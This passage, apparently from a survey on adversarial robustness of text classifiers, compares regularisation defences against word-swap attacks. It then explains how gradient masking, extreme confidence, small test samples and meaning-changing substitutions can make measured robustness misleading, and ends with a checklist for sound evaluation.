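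Output matching reduced the success of all four attacks, by 6 points for TREPAT and by 12 to 18 for the others. It also did better than ordinary adversarial training against each of them. How much of this counts as transfer depends on which attacks supplied the training samples. In the 2021 benchmark, ASCC lost about half of its gain under TextFooler when the attacker used other synonyms, so its protection depended partly, but not entirely, on which synonyms the attacker used.

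FIM, named after the Fisher information matrix, penalises the directions in which the model is most sensitive. It is the only penalty of this kind tested on a text classifier under attack in the works cited here. It gave no clear protection against any of the four attacks and made the model noticeably worse against TREPAT. One would expect this if a penalty at the clean text controls only very small shifts, but results from one dataset aren't enough to settle the question.

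FAT's result is the most surprising. In its own paper it added 46 points under TextFooler on IMDB, but here it changed almost nothing. The difference could be partly due to shorter training and to tweets being much shorter than film reviews.

The last row of the table shows a different type of defence, which the study itself proposes. A language model rewrites each incoming text several times, and the classifier averages its predictions over all versions. Attacks against it succeeded at rates at least 14 points lower than against any of the penalties. The rewriting adds computation every time a text is classified.

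### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows about a defence can look for its weaknesses. The harmful-content study assumes that attackers know every detail of the detector, but it uses four standard attacks, none of which targets a specific defence.

The way SAFER and RanMASK combine predictions over random copies of a text can greatly affect their accuracy under attack. Li and colleagues normally averaged the logits over the copies. When they used voting instead, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 78.6% for SAFER and from 21.5% to 68.6% for a version of RanMASK that hides 5% of the words. Clean accuracy stayed the same in both cases.

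TextFooler relies on small changes in the model's scores. Nearly all the copies vote for the same class, so swapping one word rarely changes the result, and the attack stops trying to replace that word. An attacker who knew about the voting could use a search that needs only the predicted labels. Li and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the logits when testing a defence.

Some defences have been tested against white-box attacks. SemRoDe gained 12.0 points, and FAT gained 46.4 on IMDB. These attacks use the model's parameters but don't exploit the design of the penalty. Few tests of text classifiers have been as thorough as Engstrom and colleagues' attack on logit pairing for images, or Han and colleagues' tests of language models with attackers trained against them.

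### Gains by type of defence and attack

The table gives the gain over an undefended model in percentage points. An asterisk marks a fall in attack success on PHEME. The other figures are rises in accuracy under attack or, for inserted sentences, in F1. The datasets and attacks differ, so only the sign and rough size of the gains are comparable. "n/a" means the defence uses no candidate words in training, and a dash means the works cited here report no test.

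| Type of defence | Other search, same words | Other candidate words | Letters | Rephrased or inserted sentences | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching outputs on word swaps | ATFL +58.0 | ASCC +9.1 | +12.3* | +6.0* | ATFL +50.5 (attack used in training) |
| Matching embeddings or representations | FTML +49.3, SemRoDe +12.6 to +17.2 | SemRoDe +16.6 | FTML +13.0*, SemRoDe +10.8, SIWCon +50.6 | FTML −3.7* | SemRoDe +12.0 |
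| Labelled training on embedding shifts | n/a | FreeLB++ +14.6 to +32.4, FAT +1.2* | FAT +0.5* | FAT 0.0* | FAT +46.4 |
| Virtual adversarial training | n/a | – | – | +6.6 | – |
| Jacobian penalty | n/a | – | – | +1.5 | – |
| Fisher penalty (FIM) | n/a | −0.8* | +0.3* | −8.7* | – |
| InfoBERT | n/a | +12.7 | – | +5.6 | – |

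## When measured robustness is misleading

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robustness. Some penalties raise this accuracy by disrupting the attacker's search without removing the adversarial examples. A model can also score well under attack because it ignores changes in wording that should alter its answer.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes gradients uninformative, so attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. In a well-known case, Engstrom and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a network trained with adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet to 0.6%. Like Kannan and colleagues, who proposed the defence, they used an attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient, but they ran it for up to 1,000 steps instead of the default 20. Logit pairing had made the loss around some images bumpier, so the attack needed more steps to find an adversarial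 example. At the largest permitted change, the protected network was about as vulnerable as a normally trained one. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the network they had released, but said their published figures came from other networks.

Mosbach and colleagues tested a wider range of networks and tuned the attack for each dataset. The table shows percentage accuracy on handwritten digits. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. SPSA is an attack that estimates the direction of each step using only the model's outputs.

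| Training | 40 small steps | 200 large steps | 200 large steps, 10,000 starting points | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 | 44.8 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 | 54.1 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0 | 93.8 | 88.9 | 94.4 |
| Adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 | 92.9 |

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing lost almost all their protection, while adversarial logit pairing kept most of its accuracy. However, its advantage over adversarial training was small, and on Tiny ImageNet a model released by Kannan and colleagues fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. The pairing network in the table used labels only for the clean images, so a labelled loss on the perturbed input is not always necessary on images, although the similar TRADES loss failed on text.

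Gradient masking is less of a concern for text, because attacks such as TextFooler and PWWS use the model's scores, not its gradients. In tests by Wang and colleagues, such attacks revealed the weakness of clean logit pairing from the start. ATFL was equally robust to these and to gradient-based attacks, so misleading gradients alone can't explain its results.

But attacks that use only scores can also get stuck. SPSA, which needs no gradients, left clean logit pairing at 44.8% accuracy, while the tuned gradient attack reduced it to 4.1%. TextFooler works through the words in a fixed order and never returns to an earlier choice, so a misleading score at one word can spoil the rest of its search. Trying several search methods reduces this risk. On short texts, an evaluator can instead test every variant. A sentence with six replaceable words and five options for each has only 15,625 variants.

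### Extreme confidence

Attacks that use a model's scores rely on small differences between them. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed that extreme confidence alone can hide these differences. A model is miscalibrated when its confidence doesn't match how often it is right, for example when it is 99.9% confident but wrong on one text in ten.

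Dividing a model's logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax changes its confidence but not which class has the highest score. A temperature below 1 raises confidence, and one above 1 lowers it. The rescaled model gives the same answer as the original to every text, so it has the same adversarial examples. Yet for a normally trained DeBERTa model on short film reviews, raising the average confidence from 97.1% to 99.98% in this way increased accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4%.

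For example, suppose the gap between two logits is 4, and deleting one word reduces it to 3 while deleting another reduces it to 2. At $T = 1$, the probability of the predicted class falls from 0.982 to 0.953 or 0.881, so an attack can use the larger drop to identify the second word as more important. At $T = 0.1$, the gaps become 40, 30 and 20, and all three probabilities are so close to one that they round to exactly 1 in 32-bit floating point. The attack then cannot use them to rank the two words.

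Raina and colleagues compared how each attack ranked the words before and after rescaling. The correlation was only 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler, which they attribute to a noisy signal. Rounding probably accounts for much of the noise, since rescaling could not change which deletion lowers the probability most if there were two classes and the arithmetic were exact.

The evaluator, or an attacker with access to the logits, can undo the rescaling before the attack by choosing the temperature that minimises the cross-entropy on a set of labelled clean texts. The attack then searches for adversarial examples against the rescaled model, and the evaluator tests them on the original one. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after this correction. DeepWordBug is the typo attack.

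| Training | TextFooler | TextFooler, corrected | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 17.8 | 17.8 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Normal, confidence raised afterwards | 54.4 | 17.8 | 65.6 | 21.6 |
| Normal, with normalised updates | 47.2 | 18.8 | 59.1 | 21.1 |
| PGD | 19.9 | 19.9 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| PGD, with normalised updates | 58.0 | 17.7 | 67.0 | 25.7 |
| ASCC | 15.1 | 15.1 | 26.8 | 26.8 |
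| ASCC, with normalised updates | 54.3 | 15.1 | 67.4 | 26.8 |

The rows with normalised updates show how a developer could create the illusion of robustness by accident. Normalisation rescales every gradient to the same length before each update, which keeps the updates large even when the loss is small. This raised the normally trained model's average confidence to 99.96%, compared with 97.0% under the more common practice of shortening only very long gradients.

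Extremely low confidence has a similar effect. Raina and colleagues lowered average confidence to 50.00007%, barely above an even split between the two classes. Accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 32.2%, and the usual correction hardly changed it. They had to search directly for the temperature at which the attack did the most damage to bring accuracy down to 22.0%. On AG News, low confidence raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 59.2%.

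Testing a model on adversarial examples made for another model is a less reliable check than temperature correction. DDi-AT, an adversarial training method from image research that normalises its updates, scored 56.5% under TextFooler. It scored 52.5% on examples made for the normally trained model, but only 18.4% after temperature correction.

Examples made for another model can, however, help rule out confidence as the sole cause of a gain, because changing a model's confidence without changing its answers can't improve its accuracy on a fixed set of texts. On texts altered to fool a CNN, an LSTM trained with ATFL was 20 points more accurate than a normally trained LSTM, so at least this part of its protection is real. No one has measured ATFL's accuracy under direct attack after temperature correction. The correction would be particularly useful for penalties on the loss gradient, because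 a model can shrink that gradient by becoming more confident.

Overconfidence can also inflate the measured robustness of models trained with temperature scaling, the most successful defence in the benchmark by Wang and Lin. A model trained with its logits divided by 10 learns larger logits to compensate, so it becomes overconfident if the division stops at test time. On short film reviews, Wang and Lin's version raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler by 31 points without any correction for confidence. Raina and colleagues, who proposed the method, tested it with the correction, using DeBERTa and a training temperature of 200. On the same reviews, accuracy under TextFooler rose by 8 points, from 18.8% to 26.8%. On tweets labelled by emotion, the gain was less than one point. The models and temperatures differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the larger gain came from overconfidence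 rather than robustness.

### Small samples and easy attacks

Researchers often test only a few hundred texts. If a model classifies a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ randomly chosen texts correctly, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}\,(1 - \hat{p})}{n}}$$

For ATFL's accuracy of 88% on 200 AG News texts, the 95% margin of error is $1.96 \times \sqrt{0.88 \times 0.12 / 200} \approx 0.045$, so the accuracy on all such texts could plausibly lie between 83.5% and 92.5%. With 1,000 texts the margin would be 2.0 points, and with the full test set of 7,600 it would be 0.7. Wang and Lin criticise the use of small subsets and run the attacks in their own benchmark on the entire test set.

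Comparisons between defences are somewhat more precise when each defence faces the same texts. The comparison then depends only on the texts where one defence succeeds and the other fails. If both were equally good, each of these texts would be as likely to favour one as the other. All of them would favour the same defence by chance about 6% of the time if there were five such texts, and about 3% of the time if there were six. With 200 texts, a lead of less than three points (six texts) therefore can't be significant at the usual 5% level. For the CNN on AG News, ATFL's lead of two points over interval bound propagation is too small, while its lead of 11 points over plain adversarial training is easily large enough.

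These calculations account only for variation from the choice of test texts. Retraining the same model with a different random seed can change the result much more. In one set of DDi-AT runs, accuracy under PWWS averaged 50.6% (± 21.2 points). After temperature correction, it averaged 28.1% (± 2.1 points), so most of the variation came from differences in how overconfident the runs were.

Measured robustness also depends on how many queries the attack can make. The query limit in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, for example, ruled out genetic search. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) compared genetic search with TextFooler's search under identical restrictions on substitutions, and genetic search succeeded more often. Earlier results had suggested the opposite because TextFooler had used looser restrictions. An attacker who can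 make more queries might therefore lower accuracy further than the benchmark indicates. Raising the query limit until accuracy stops falling is one way to check.

Relying on widely used software can also make a test outdated. Wang and Lin note that the TextAttack library contains only attacks developed before 2021. The choice of candidate words can have an even larger effect, since defences tested on the attacker's synonym list lost more than half their gain when that list was hidden.

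### Ignoring changes that matter

Every consistency term assumes that the clean and perturbed texts should get the same answer. When a substitution changes the meaning, the term trains the model to make a mistake. The evaluation has the same problem, because it still counts the original label as correct, so a model scores higher if it ignores the change.

How often attacks appear to preserve a text's meaning depends on what evaluators ask people. In the studies that introduced TextFooler and the genetic attack, people mostly gave altered texts their original label. Morris and colleagues instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the researchers' minimum acceptable score of 4. In one example, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic"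 to "sappy" in a film review. The classifier switched from positive to negative, which seems correct for the new text.

Crowdworkers in the study by Hauser and colleagues also tended to disagree that the new words preserved the meaning, whether they saw the words alone or in context. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) gives two reasons for such failures. Attacks that use WordNet ignore which sense of a word the sentence uses, and the grammar checker meant to filter out bad substitutions misses most wrong verb forms.

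Studies that asked about the label or answer found fewer problems:

- *Double Perturbation* (2021) had annotators judge the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym swap. Their judgement stayed the same for 85% of the original examples and 71% of the examples that the study's search had made vulnerable.
- *Adversarial Robustness of Visual Dialog* (2022) tested questions about images. In 82.0% of judgements the swap left the answer unchanged, in 9.6% it changed the answer, and in the rest the judges were unsure.

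The two sets of results are compatible, because a substitution can change a review's meaning and still leave it positive. If only the label matters, most substitutions are acceptable. But a consistency term also penalises changes in confidence. When a swap makes a review less enthusiastic, a good model should become somewhat less confident that the review is positive, but the term discourages this.

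Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's similarity limits and added a grammar check to produce TFAdjusted. Its success rate was below 20%, compared with over 80% for TextFooler. Much of the vulnerability that TextFooler measures may therefore come from substitutions that people would reject. However, TFAdjusted still fooled undefended BERT on 58.3% of the rumour tweets in the harmful-content study. The quality of the substitutions also affected training, since Morris and colleagues found that training on TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy, while training on TFAdjusted's did not.

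Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, measured the opposite error, in which a model keeps its answer when the correct answer has changed. They replaced one word with an antonym in sentence pairs from the entailment dataset MNLI, and counted the attack as successful if the model's answer stayed the same. They compared normal training with A2T, a form of adversarial training on word swaps, and with SAFER, which trains on random synonym swaps.

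| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Normal | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| BERT | A2T | 84.4 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| BERT | SAFER | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| BERT | Balanced | 84.7 | 25.7 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa | Normal | 87.7 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| RoBERTa | A2T | 87.0 | 19.8 | 56.8 |
| RoBERTa | SAFER | 86.2 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| RoBERTa | Balanced | 87.4 | 27.5 | 33.0 |

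SAFER gave the best protection against synonym changes but made both models miss more antonym changes. BERT's clean accuracy stayed almost the same, so clean accuracy is a poor way to detect this problem. Even without a defence, the normally trained models missed more than half of the antonym changes. In a test on pairs of questions, BERT predicted with 97.6% confidence that "What's the sameness between analog and digital system?" duplicated a question about their main difference.

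The antonym figures probably overstate the error rate somewhat, because an antonym doesn't always change the correct answer. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out pairs labelled neutral. The comparison between training methods is more reliable, since all of them were tested with the same kind of attack. A2T barely changed the antonym figures, so protection against synonyms doesn't have to make a model less sensitive to real changes.

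Balanced training, their own method, adds a contrastive loss. For a text $x$, a synonym version $x_s$ and an antonym version $x_a$, its simpler form adds

$$\alpha\, d(x, x_s) + \beta \max\big(0,\; m - d(x, x_a)\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two representations. The first part pulls the synonym version closer, as a consistency term does. The second pushes the antonym version away until it is at least $m$ from the original. The table shows a variant that compares the two distances directly. It cut antonym errors by about 23 points but gave up much of SAFER's protection against synonyms. Since both training and testing used antonyms, the results don't show whether it also helps with other changes of meaning, such as an altered date or number.

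SAFER trains without a consistency term, and none of the works cited here measures antonym errors for the penalties on outputs, representations or gradients. The risk of such errors seems greatest for FTML, which moves the embeddings of listed synonyms to almost the same point. If the list contained a wrong pair, the model could hardly distinguish the two words in any sentence.

### What a sound evaluation needs

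A convincing test of a regularised text model would include the following checks, with the same limits for the undefended model and all competing defences:

- Attack with several search methods, including at least one that needs no gradients, and increase the number of steps, restarts or queries until accuracy stops falling. For short texts, test every permitted variant.
- Correct the temperature before each attack, then test the resulting texts on the original model. If its confidence is very low, search for the temperature that helps the attack most.
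- Use at least 1,000 texts or the full test set, repeat the training with several random seeds, and report intervals.
- Take the attacker's candidate words from a source that the defence did not use in training, and add typos and rephrased sentences.
- Design at least one attack around the defence itself. For a defence that aligns clean and attacked texts, it could search for texts whose representations stay close to those of clean texts from the wrong class.
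- Have people label a sample of the successful adversarial examples without seeing the originals, and report how many keep their label.
- Measure how often the model misses changes that should alter its answer, such as antonyms, negations and different numbers.
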